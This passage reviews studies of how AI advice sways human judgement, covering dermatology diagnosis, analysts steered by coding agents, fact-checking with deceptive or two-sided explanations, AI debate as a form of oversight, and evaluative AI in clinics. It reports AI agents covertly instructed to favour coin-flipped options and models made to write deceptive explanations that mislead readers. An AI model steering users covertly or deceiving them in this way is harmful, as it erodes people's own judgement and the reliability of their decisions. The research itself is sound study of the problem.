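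The researchers tried to separate expertise from difficulty by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They counted people as deferential if they got cases right only when the AI was right. After adjustment, the students were about 7 points more likely than the physicians to be deferential, with an interval from just above zero to 13. This measure has a related flaw, because each person saw only two or three cases on which the AI was wrong. Someone who lacked the knowledge to diagnose those cases would count as deferential even if they never looked at the AI's answer.

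The study also offers some evidence that explanations can sway physicians. Half of all participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Among physicians with written explanations, seeing the answer first raised the deferential share by 19 points, more than with any other aid. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's own department, Columbia DBMI, describes the effect of explanations as fading sharply but not completely with clinical training, which seems a fair reading.

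Written explanations did help the physicians in one way, by making them more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI, and the benefit held even when the AI's prediction was wrong. The 0.49 is a rough estimate because the 153 physicians were divided among four kinds of aid. A physician who knows which diagnoses are uncertain can order a test or call a dermatologist, so this benefit matters more in a clinic than in an experiment that ends with the first answer. For lay participants, however, written explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI's prediction was wrong.

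The difference probably arises because physicians can evaluate the AI's stated reasons. If the AI cites an "irregular border", they can look for one, and they know how many harmless conditions also have one. Lay participants lacked this knowledge and gained mainly by following the AI more.

The experiment has limits that apply to both groups. Nobody could examine a patient or ask how long a mark had been there. GPT-4V is now an old model, and the researchers acknowledge that their prompt may have made its explanations sound more confident.

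### A coin flip in place of a right answer

If expertise protects people because they can check an AI's reasons against what they know, it should protect them less where knowledge doesn't settle the question. Many professional decisions are like this. An economist, for example, may have two sound ways to measure productivity and no fact that makes one of them correct. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports an October 2026 trial that measured an AI's influence on such decisions. Nobody can count over-reliance in these cases because no single answer is correct.

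The trial tested Claude Code, an Anthropic AI agent that writes and runs programs on request. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, and the third was on a fellowship there. Fifty professionals with experience in causal inference, the use of data to work out what caused what, spent about an hour using Claude Code to estimate whether a fictional farming cooperative's subsidised advice service made farms more productive, and by how much. They also had to recommend whether to extend the service to all farms or close it. The cooperative's board considered the service worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%.

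The analysts had to make four choices for which either option was defensible, including several listed in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026). They could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs. They could compare farms' productivity levels after adjusting for other differences, or compare how productivity had changed over time in farms with and without the service. They also had to decide whether to estimate the effect for every farm in the cooperative or only for enrolled farms, and how to weight the data.

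For each choice, the researchers flipped a coin to decide which option an analyst's agent would favour. They gave the agent hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change course if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip or the instructions.

The analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which option each agent favoured, so if the agents had had no influence, the figure would have been about 50%, regardless of which option was better or what each analyst would have chosen alone.

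The 86% can be converted into a more useful number. Call the options A and B. The effect of the agent's lean is

effect = share choosing A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when the agent favours B

With equal numbers in the two groups, this equals twice the agreement rate minus one: 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72, or 72 percentage points. If no analyst chose an option just to defy the agent, about 72% of the choices would have gone the other way had the coin landed differently. Out of 100 choices, those 72 would all match the agent, and half of the other 28, which depended on the analysts' own views, would match by chance, for a total of 86.

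A large effect is more surprising among analysts who had already taken a side before the agent argued for one than among those who had no view. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 60% of the analysts who had taken a side switched when the agent favoured the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. This is closer to a direct measure of lost discretion, because the analysts who switched had reached a judgement and then did not act on it.

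Neither research experience nor trust in AI reliably changed how far people followed the agent, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. Fifty analysts are too few to rule out a moderate difference, but the result makes it doubtful that research experience alone would solve the problem.

The trial is weaker evidence about the effect of reasons in particular, because no analyst worked with an agent that stated a preference without giving reasons. Every agent recommended an option, argued for it and also did the programming, so some analysts may have gone along simply because changing course meant more work. The 72 points therefore measure the combined effect of the recommendation, the arguments and the programming. MIT Solve's comparison isolated the written reasons and found a smaller effect.

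AI suggestions can do a lot of damage by themselves. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could say they didn't know. Deliberately wrong AI suggestions made people much less willing to admit they didn't know. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying them for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only a little.

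### Is following a good argument a loss?

TecnoAndroid also raises the objection that the trial's agents made honest arguments for sound methods, and that changing your mind in response to a good argument is reasonable and doesn't mean giving up your intellectual independence.

This is a strong defence of the analysts. Each heard a good case for one option, had no reason to think the source was one-sided, and may have responded sensibly. But that doesn't mean the arguments prevailed on their merits. If the case for measuring yield per hectare had been stronger, analysts who knew both cases would mostly have chosen it whichever agent they had. These analysts heard only one case each and tended to choose whatever their own agent argued for, so even those who reasoned well could reach a conclusion that depended on which agent they had.

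Another version of the objection is that the analysts may have seen that both options were acceptable and not thought the choice was worth an argument. Letting the agent decide would then be ordinary delegation, like letting a colleague pick the font. The researchers leave open whether people were persuaded or merely went along.

Each of the four earlier choices was defensible, but together they could move the estimate from one side of the board's threshold to the other. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues used only the coin flips for those choices to predict whether each analyst would recommend extending the service or closing it. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

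The researchers also randomly assigned each agent a lean on the final recommendation, but this had a much weaker direct influence. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, against 36% when it favoured the alternative. The adjusted difference was 17 points, which fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.069, one-sided). By that stage the analysts had an estimate and a clear threshold to compare it with, which may well have made it easier to disagree with the agent, although the agent had already influenced the estimate.

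The analysts' later accounts don't settle the objection either. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, while only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The German site KIberblick headlined its report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), or "Experts follow the agent without noticing", which goes further than the evidence. People who accept an argument will naturally repeat it, and when asked why they chose a method, they tend to talk about the method rather than who suggested it. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately.

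Not mentioning the agent matters more for whoever reviews the work. A manager who reads a well-argued justification will infer that the analyst weighed the options, and nothing in the text shows that a different agent would have produced an equally good case for the opposite choice.

A persuasive human colleague might have had just as much influence. Nobody in the trial worked with one, so it can't rule that out. But a single model can push many teams towards the same method. Suppose a hundred teams analyse the same kind of data and their own preferences split them evenly between two methods. Readers will see the disagreement and learn that the answer depends on the method. If all the teams use the same model, and it favours one method as strongly as the agents in the trial did, about 86 will choose that method and readers will see what looks like a consensus. IT之家 reports that the researchers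 worry about this, including in AI safety research.

The agents' influence may well be smaller in everyday use. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* notes that the researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences to measure their effect, and the trial covered a single task. KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had started, although an effect of 72 points is hard to attribute to a flexible analysis.

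The agent may have had benefits to weigh against the lost discretion. Eleven other analysts did the task without an agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the fifty who used one, and six of them made serious errors, compared with three of the fifty. But these eleven had chosen to work without AI and had less experience on average, so the comparison can't show that the agent prevented errors. If it did, an organisation might reasonably accept some influence over close calls in return for fewer serious errors, though it would still want to know which calls the agent had influenced.

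According to IT之家, the researchers suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first or present the strongest case for both options. Asking first may not be enough, because 60% of the analysts who had already taken a side switched when the agent disagreed. Presenting both cases would test the objection directly. If analysts were responding to the quality of the arguments, the coin flip should no longer predict their choices once they had heard both sides.

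## Reasons for and against: checking whether a claim is true

The coin-flip trial had no right answers, so it couldn't have shown whether analysts were choosing better, even if they had heard both cases. In fact-checking studies, researchers know whether each claim is true, so they can count how often people accept an AI's mistakes and how often they reject its correct answers.

### A reason attached to a wrong label

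In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people in the United States rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's feedback and could change their answer. About half saw only a label, "true" or "false", and the rest also saw a reason for it. The researchers made roughly half of the feedback wrong on purpose by having GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, explain why false headlines were true and why true ones were false.

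One false headline reported that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour and named a city on the route. The honest explanation was that the organisation had announced no such event.

A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively.

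The researchers also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. If someone's rating is already roughly right, an honest explanation can move it only slightly closer to the truth, while a deceptive one can move it a long way off, so the larger change doesn't mean falsehoods are easier to argue for.

People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not detectably better protected against deceptive explanations. In an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) reported that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. But participants believed false headlines less when the stated reasons, even if true, didn't support the label. So readers do examine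 explanations to some extent, and a paragraph arguing the opposite might help them do so.

### Five ways to help someone check a claim

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested that idea in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* with 80 online workers, 16 in each of five groups. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a collection that people had written from Wikipedia articles to fool others, so they were harder than most everyday claims. The AI was GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It judged 78% of the claims correctly when given ten Wikipedia passages for each. The model is long obsolete, but we can still learn from how readers handled its right and wrong answers.

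One group saw only the claim. A second also saw the ten passages. A third saw the model's verdict with a paragraph justifying it (a one-sided explanation). A fourth saw two paragraphs side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, with no verdict. The last group saw both the passages and the one-sided explanation.

Si and colleagues call the pair of paragraphs a contrastive explanation. Other researchers use that name for a different design, in which the AI explains why it prefers its answer to the one the person was likely to give.

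The last column of the table shows the sensitivity formula applied to the group averages. "Following" the model here means giving the same answer as the model, whether or not the person saw its verdict.

| What people saw | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
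| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

People given one-sided explanations did worse than chance on the claims the model got wrong. Two-sided explanations raised accuracy on those claims by 21 percentage points but lowered it by 14 points on the claims the model got right. Both differences were statistically significant.

The model was right far more often than it was wrong, so the loss outweighed the gain. The rates in the table imply that about 69% of answers overall were correct with two-sided explanations, compared with the 74% that Si and colleagues measured with one-sided ones. If the rates were the same with other models, two-sided explanations would lead to more correct answers only when the model was right on fewer than 60% of claims. An organisation might still prefer them if accepting the model's mistakes did much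 more harm than discarding its correct answers.

People agreed with the model less often when they saw two-sided explanations, on about 67% of claims compared with 82% for one-sided ones. But they were not noticeably better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones (sensitivity was practically the same). With only 16 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement.

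It also changed two things at once, giving the two-sided group a second argument and removing the verdict, so some of the fall in agreement may have come from the missing verdict. Agreement might fall less in a grant programme that added opposing reasons but kept its AI's recommendation.

Passages gave somewhat better sensitivity than either kind of explanation alone, but people took two and a half minutes per claim with passages and one minute with a one-sided explanation. They must still have skimmed, since the ten passages came to nearly 1,900 words.

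### One claim, argued both ways

An invented example is the claim "Trains have crossed Dunmore Bridge ever since it opened in 1890." The paragraph in favour might read, "A railway company paid for the bridge, which opened in 1890, and trains still cross it every day." The paragraph against might read, "The bridge opened in 1890 for road traffic, and the company didn't lay tracks across it until 1902."

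Someone who reads only the first paragraph has no obvious reason to doubt the claim. The second paragraph shows that a different account is possible. Both give 1890 as the opening date, but they differ on when the trains came. Rereading the first paragraph with this in mind, the reader notices that it gives no date for the first train. A railway company's money and today's trains are both compatible with tracks laid in 1902. The reader can now reject the claim, or look up one date instead of reading the bridge's whole history.

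Now suppose the claim is true, and the model made up "1902" because it was told to argue against the claim. The reader sees the same words, reasons just as carefully and gets the wrong answer. The reader can compare the paragraphs to see which is more specific or coherent, but needs outside evidence to learn whether the date is real.

In Si and colleagues' experiment, a model wrote paragraphs for and against claims. One true claim was that Neptune had more than 13 moons. In the paragraph against it, the model gave the number as 14 and presented this as a contradiction, an error that an attentive reader could catch. A false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in all-time wins, when he was fifth. In the paragraph for it, the model repeated the false ranking and cited Wikipedia, which misled some readers.

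When people explained how they had judged a claim after reading paragraphs for and against it, about 42% of their answers described weighing which side was stronger. In another 27%, people adopted an answer because both paragraphs ended up supporting it. For example, the model sometimes declared a claim true when instructed to argue that it was false. This gave readers a useful clue, which they would lose with a model that was better at defending falsehoods.

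Giving both sides equal space can also make a settled question look open. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had a model write up to 250 words for and up to 250 words against each answer to a set of exam problems. The case against one correct solution to a calculus problem listed mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting to halve a result, although the solution contained none of them. A reader who can't do the calculus may still conclude that the answer is doubtful.

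Two paragraphs also take longer to read than one. At MIT Solve, reading 500 words on each of five criteria would have taken about ten minutes, four times as long as screeners had for the whole application.

The order of the paragraphs may matter too. Palod and colleagues always put the case in favour first. Researchers who study AI debates often swap the order, because judges may favour whichever side they read last. A programme could randomise the order for each application, so that any bias would not always favour the same decision.

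### A second test, with the AI's answer in view

Palod and colleagues' experiment avoids one problem with the fact-checking test, because every participant saw the AI's answer. They recruited people who had finished high school and assigned 25 to each of five groups. The questions came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, and few participants could have solved them unaided. Each participant judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, were correct. Four of the eight were.

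Some participants saw the model's reasoning trace (the long working-out it produces before answering) or a summary of the trace. Others saw an explanation that another model wrote afterwards. The sensitivity figures again come from applying the formula to the reported rates.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 0.16 |
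| One-sided explanation | 74% | 58% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 0.39 |

The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was lowest with two-sided explanations, at 41%, compared with 44% for one-sided explanations and 47% for the answer alone. They conclude that only the two-sided format really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

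The paper's own figures don't support the word "only". People who saw the reasoning trace accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often than people who saw the answer alone, and accepted wrong ones no more often. Overall accuracy with the trace was 60.4%, the same as with two-sided explanations.

People accepted both right and wrong answers less often with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones, and the drop was larger for wrong answers. Two-sided explanations may therefore have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, as well as making them less inclined to agree. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements. Even if the judgements were independent, the 11-point difference in wrong answers accepted would have a 95% interval from about −3 to 25. Overall accuracy differed by just 2 points.

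Two-sided explanations may also work less well for people who already know the answer. Among participants who said they immediately knew how to solve a problem, accuracy was 80% with the answer alone and 62% with reasons on both sides. The subgroups were small, so the difference may be due to chance, but a list of possible errors could plausibly make people doubt a correct answer.

Asking users which format they like won't settle which is better. Participants most often called the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer (83% of cases, compared with 72% for the two-sided one), even though it came from a model that had played no part in producing the answer.

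### Evidence within reach, and reasons that clash

People who can't tell which of two fluent paragraphs is accurate need something to check them against. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants each saw eight claims. Each claim appeared on the same screen as an AI's verdict, the AI's percentage certainty and two evidence documents that participants could open with a click. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

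One group also saw an explanation of the verdict. Another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which listed where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim. The second explanation resembles a two-sided one, but it doesn't argue for both answers.

The type of explanation made no detectable difference to how often people used the AI's verdict. With the uncertainty explanation, they used 71% of correct verdicts and 32% of wrong ones. The figures were 76% and 39% with the explanation of the verdict, and 73% and 36% with no explanation. Sensitivity was about 1.0 in all three groups. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the other experiments, because "Do more research" is an easier choice than declaring the AI wrong.

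Only three people never opened a document. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments in which most people ignored links to outside sources. Explanations reduced reading, with 83% of people without one opening every document, compared with 55% to 57% of people with one. Substituting explanations for reading, as the MIT Solve researchers feared people would, did no measurable damage here, perhaps because most people still read at least one document.

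Contradictions can also help people spot wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it linked to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

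In a study by Kim and colleagues, some explanations contradicted themselves. People relied less on wrong answers with these explanations than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or with none. The study used contradictions that arose naturally in the models' output instead of assigning them at random, so the questions with contradictory explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. But the result fits Si and colleagues' finding that when participants correctly rejected a wrong one-sided explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself.

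A contradiction in an AI's explanation is a useful warning only if it appears more often when the AI is wrong. Two-sided explanations always contain one, because they give reasons both for and against the claim. Readers therefore have to judge how well each side is supported, which is much harder than noticing a contradiction.

### Two AIs in front of a judge

In debate, a more demanding version of the two-sided format, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. Researchers proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Debaters can attack each other's claims over several rounds, which isn't possible when two paragraphs are written separately. In the Dunmore Bridge example, the side in favour could ask its opponent for a source for "1902".

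Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on disputed claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics to act as judges. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either one. In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time. Each condition had 448 sessions.

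Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before a debate to 70.1% after it, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. When that adviser argued against a judge who was initially right, the judge gave up the correct answer about half the time. Debate also gave judges a better sense of when they were right. Among sceptics, though, debate's advantage over the single adviser was only about 5 points and could have been due to chance.

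Did debate improve judges' sensitivity, or did it just remove their tendency to agree with whoever was speaking? The session counts allow a rough answer. Judges followed the single adviser about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a sensitivity of 0.67. When right and wrong advice are equally common, a judge with no bias towards accepting advice would be correct at a rate of

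accuracy = Φ(d′ / 2)

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a proportion. For 0.67, that gives 63%. Judges who merely stopped being too agreeable would therefore have fallen well short of the 70% that debate achieved. This is the best evidence here that hearing both sides can improve sensitivity. Still, debate judges also saw more text and more cited evidence than judges with one adviser, so the extra material may account for part of the gain.

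The comparison also makes debate look better than it should, because the single adviser was wrong half the time and few organisations would use such an adviser. If judges followed right and wrong advice at the same rates, a single adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would lead to more correct decisions than debate did.

A newer experiment gives weaker support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five conditions and had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argue about unfamiliar science and technology. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate and fell from 51% to 49% after a session with one adviser. But the debate group began below chance, so even random guessing would have raised its score. The final scores differ by 9 points, which could easily be due to chance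 with groups of this size.

Older results were mixed. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 78% of the time after AI debates and 80% after hearing one AI adviser. When people argued instead, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after hearing one adviser. The researchers partly blamed the AI debaters, older models that quoted little useful evidence and repeated themselves. The single AI adviser, also an older model, was poor at defending wrong answers, so hearing only one side did less harm.

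According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but it didn't help consistently when everyone had the same information. A grant reviewer's situation is closer to the second case, because the reviewer has the whole application. Opposing arguments might still draw the reviewer's attention to a passage they had skimmed, but they would have to go back and read it. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes each, and a reviewer could use that time to read the application instead.

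## Evidence without a verdict: diagnosis and trauma care

When an AI writes one paragraph for a claim and another against it, it still chooses which points the reader considers, and it may invent a detail, such as a date, to fill out the weaker side. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes evaluative AI, a design in which the system does not argue for a conclusion. The person picks a hypothesis, the system shows evidence for and against it, and the person draws the conclusion.

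Miller introduces the idea with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do, whether sure or not, and then argues for it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence on both sides, but never an answer. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which they would prefer, only three chose Bluster, yet most decision support works like Bluster.

### Why drop the recommendation?

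A doctor who receives a diagnosis from an AI, along with its reasons, has to work out both what is wrong with the patient and whether the AI is right. The reasons mainly help the doctor check the AI. Miller argues that a recommendation also makes people fixate on one answer and look for evidence to support it, and that a doctor who disagrees with the answer gets no further help.

A contrastive explanation doesn't solve this. If a doctor asks why the system chose melanoma over a harmless mole, the explanation gives reasons for melanoma and against a mole, but never the best case for a mole. Miller is only slightly less critical of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can take the advice. The advice comes later but still covers only the system's top answer.

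Miller also thinks evaluative AI suits the way experts reason. They tend to form a few hunches quickly and then look for evidence for and against each one. Miller cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best performers jumped to a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better.

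If an AI recommends rejecting a grant application and adds some reasons for accepting it, the reviewer starts from "reject" and considers whether to depart from it. Evaluative AI could present the same facts without a verdict, so the reviewer has no answer to start from. The reviewer can also compare any two options and ask about one that the system considers unlikely.

Miller recommends the design for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where an accountable person has time to explore. Miller concedes that Bluster may be more useful for trivial or hurried decisions.

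### One lesion, two diagnoses

Miller's example is a lesion on a patient's back. The tool narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that rarely spreads. The tool lists the lesion's location and colour, some scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for this diagnosis, and the asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour as evidence against it.

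A doctor also needs to know how much each finding matters. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called weight of evidence. If the only candidates are melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, a finding's weight in favour of melanoma is

weight = log (share of melanomas with the finding ÷ share of basal cell carcinomas with the finding)

A positive weight supports melanoma, and a negative one supports basal cell carcinoma. The figures below are invented.

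| Finding | Melanomas with it | Basal cell carcinomas with it | Weight for melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric shape | 60% | 20% | +1.10 |
| Recent colour change | 50% | 20% | +0.92 |
| Scarring | 10% | 30% | −1.10 |
| Occasional bleeding | 20% | 40% | −0.69 |

The weights add up to about 0.2. If the findings are independent, this combination is only 1.25 times as likely with melanoma as with basal cell carcinoma. The doctor can see from this table that the evidence is nearly balanced, whereas a conventional tool might output "melanoma" and give the shape and the colour change as reasons.

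Now the patient mentions that the colour changed after a bad scratch. The doctor disregards that finding, and the remaining evidence favours basal cell carcinoma by two to one. Le and colleagues model this step by multiplying each weight by an importance that the person sets, which can be zero. The doctor also knows that basal cell carcinoma is much more common, but orders a biopsy because missing a melanoma is much more dangerous.

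*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool that generates positive and negative evidence of this kind from images of skin lesions. The first direct test of the design used an easier subject.

### House prices and word puzzles

Le and colleagues asked 302 lay people to judge whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price, given six facts about it. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

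"Following" again includes choosing the same price as a prediction the person never saw, and the sensitivity figures again come from the group averages.

| What people saw | Wrong predictions followed | Right predictions rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.28 |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 54% | 41% | 0.12 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53% | 24% | 0.61 |

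People who saw evidence on all three prices followed far fewer wrong predictions than people who saw the model's answer, and rejected only a few more right ones. They were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, an improvement that the two-sided texts in fact-checking never clearly produced. Every group took about 18 minutes. Hiding the prediction wasn't enough by itself. People who saw evidence for an unnamed price often couldn't tell what it supported, and relied on their own knowledge of houses instead.

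The researchers also report better decisions, measured by the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes. The average score was 0.267 with evidence on all three prices and 0.290 with the prediction, where lower is better. But the score depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Someone who gave every chosen answer a 50% chance of being right would have scored 0.25, better than any group's average. The improvement may therefore come partly from less overconfidence, as well as from more right answers.

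A later experiment found a greater slowdown. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with simulated AI help that was right 70% of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. The two groups' accuracy did not differ detectably.

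Recommendations did lower the amount of evidence people wanted before they said that a theme was present, especially when the recommendation came with an explanation. People whose AI gave no recommendation wanted about as much evidence as people with no AI. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias because comparing accuracy would not reveal it.

This bias may not have done any harm. People working without AI were very reluctant to say yes, so the recommendations moved them closer to neutral, which is an improvement if missing a theme is as bad as imagining one. The gap between a bare recommendation and evidence alone was also only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, though the effect of adding an explanation was clearer.

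### The clinician as judge

Researchers at the University of Milano-Bicocca have developed a medical version that gives no verdict. In their judicial protocol, the clinician sees arguments for two competing diagnoses and decides between them, as a judge would.

Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, tested this approach with 16 spine surgeons and radiologists, who looked for fractures in 18 difficult X-rays. The clinicians first made their own diagnosis, then saw two heat maps, one showing evidence for a fracture and the other evidence against, and could change their answer. Experienced clinicians became more accurate on complex cases (p = 0.045). Less experienced ones benefited less, perhaps because two opposing explanations were too much to take in.

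Every clinician in this test looked at each X-ray twice, so the improvement might have come from the second look. The clinicians also never received an ordinary recommendation, which might have helped more.

Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, designed a study that includes the missing comparison with ordinary advice. Medical students and clinicians in Milan diagnose five written cases with a single recommendation and an explanation, then five under a "judicial protocol" that gives them two competing diagnoses. Depending on the participant, the arguments for the two diagnoses come from one system or from two separate systems, one for each diagnosis. The researchers were still collecting data when they described the study in 2025 and had no results. They acknowledge that because everyone gets the single recommendation first, the effect of practice could be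 mistaken for an effect of the protocol.

The study also introduces a 22-item questionnaire on people's sense of agency, covering how far they felt steered by the system, whether the decisions felt like their own, and how responsible they felt for them. The answers are useful, but they don't measure discretion. In the coin-flip trial, for example, many analysts felt that the final recommendation was their own, although coin flips had determined many of the choices behind it.

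In *How to Explain in XAI?*, a plan for the same study, Fregosi expects the single recommendation to lead to more accurate diagnoses. It will be right 80% of the time and requires less of the clinician. Fregosi hopes the judicial versions will give people a stronger sense of agency and more confidence in their final answers.

Fregosi also says that the arguments in a judicial protocol need not be factual, since their purpose is to persuade, which is a major departure from Miller's design. Clinicians can learn from real evidence against a diagnosis, but an invented argument only tests whether they can recognise that it is false. The less experienced clinicians, who gained least from the X-ray test, would probably find that hardest.

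Clinicians seem to value seeing alternatives. *CHORAL* (2026) compared a single AI agent with a system in which several agents deliberate over a patient's data. Clinicians rated the multi-agent system higher for revealing other interpretations and reasons to challenge the AI's judgement. But the two systems also differed in other ways, and the ratings don't show whether anyone caught more mistakes.

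### Trauma care against the clock

Emergency medicine is a hard test for evidence without a verdict, because clinicians have little time to explore the evidence. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 35 clinicians, mostly surgeons and emergency physicians, from six American health systems. Each worked through 12 simulated cases based on real injured children. For each case, they listened to a spoken report of about 90 seconds and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. The researchers chose cases in which one of these decisions was borderline.

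Each clinician handled three cases without AI. For three others, a display gathered the findings as the report went on and marked abnormal ones. For the remaining six, the same display added a recommendation on each decision once the report ended. Nine of these 12 recommendations were right.

Clinicians given both information and recommendations by an AI had 1.80 times the odds of deciding correctly compared with clinicians who had no AI (95% interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone had no clear effect (odds ratio 1.26, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.98). Adding recommendations to the information may have helped, but the interval for that comparison (0.96 to 2.14) includes the possibility of no effect. Neither kind of help made clinicians detectably slower.

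The timing of the answers makes it less certain that the recommendations caused the improvement. The table shows how often final answers were right, grouped by when clinicians chose them.

| Help | Chosen during the report | Chosen after the report |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% |
| Information | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendations | 64% | 68% |

Some of the apparent benefit is probably chance. The two displays were identical until the report ended, yet answers chosen during the report were already 9 percentage points more accurate in cases where a recommendation later appeared. In about a third of decisions, the clinician had moved on before the recommendation appeared. Clinicians switched from a wrong answer to a right one after seeing a correct recommendation only 15 times. They were also about as accurate when the recommendation was wrong as when it was right, which would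 be odd if they were relying on it.

The clinicians disagreed about whether they wanted recommendations. Eighteen said they had considered them, while twelve had ignored them. One senior emergency physician welcomed conflicting advice, even when it was wrong, because it gave them a reason to stop and think. A senior surgeon found such conflicts "discomfiting" and said they led to "second guessing". Another emergency physician had changed some decisions without always being sure the changes were right.

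Junior staff may have less discretion in practice. One surgical resident, a doctor still in training, expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency, assuming it had learned from the best practice. Another resident thought overruling it would be hard but possible, since doctors already set aside test results that don't fit. Clinicians also worried that ignoring a recommendation could make colleagues distrust them or expose them to legal action. They had fewer concerns about information without recommendations. But the display with recommendations was the only one they clearly preferred to having no AI, which casts some doubt on Miller's show of hands for Prudence.

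### What withholding costs

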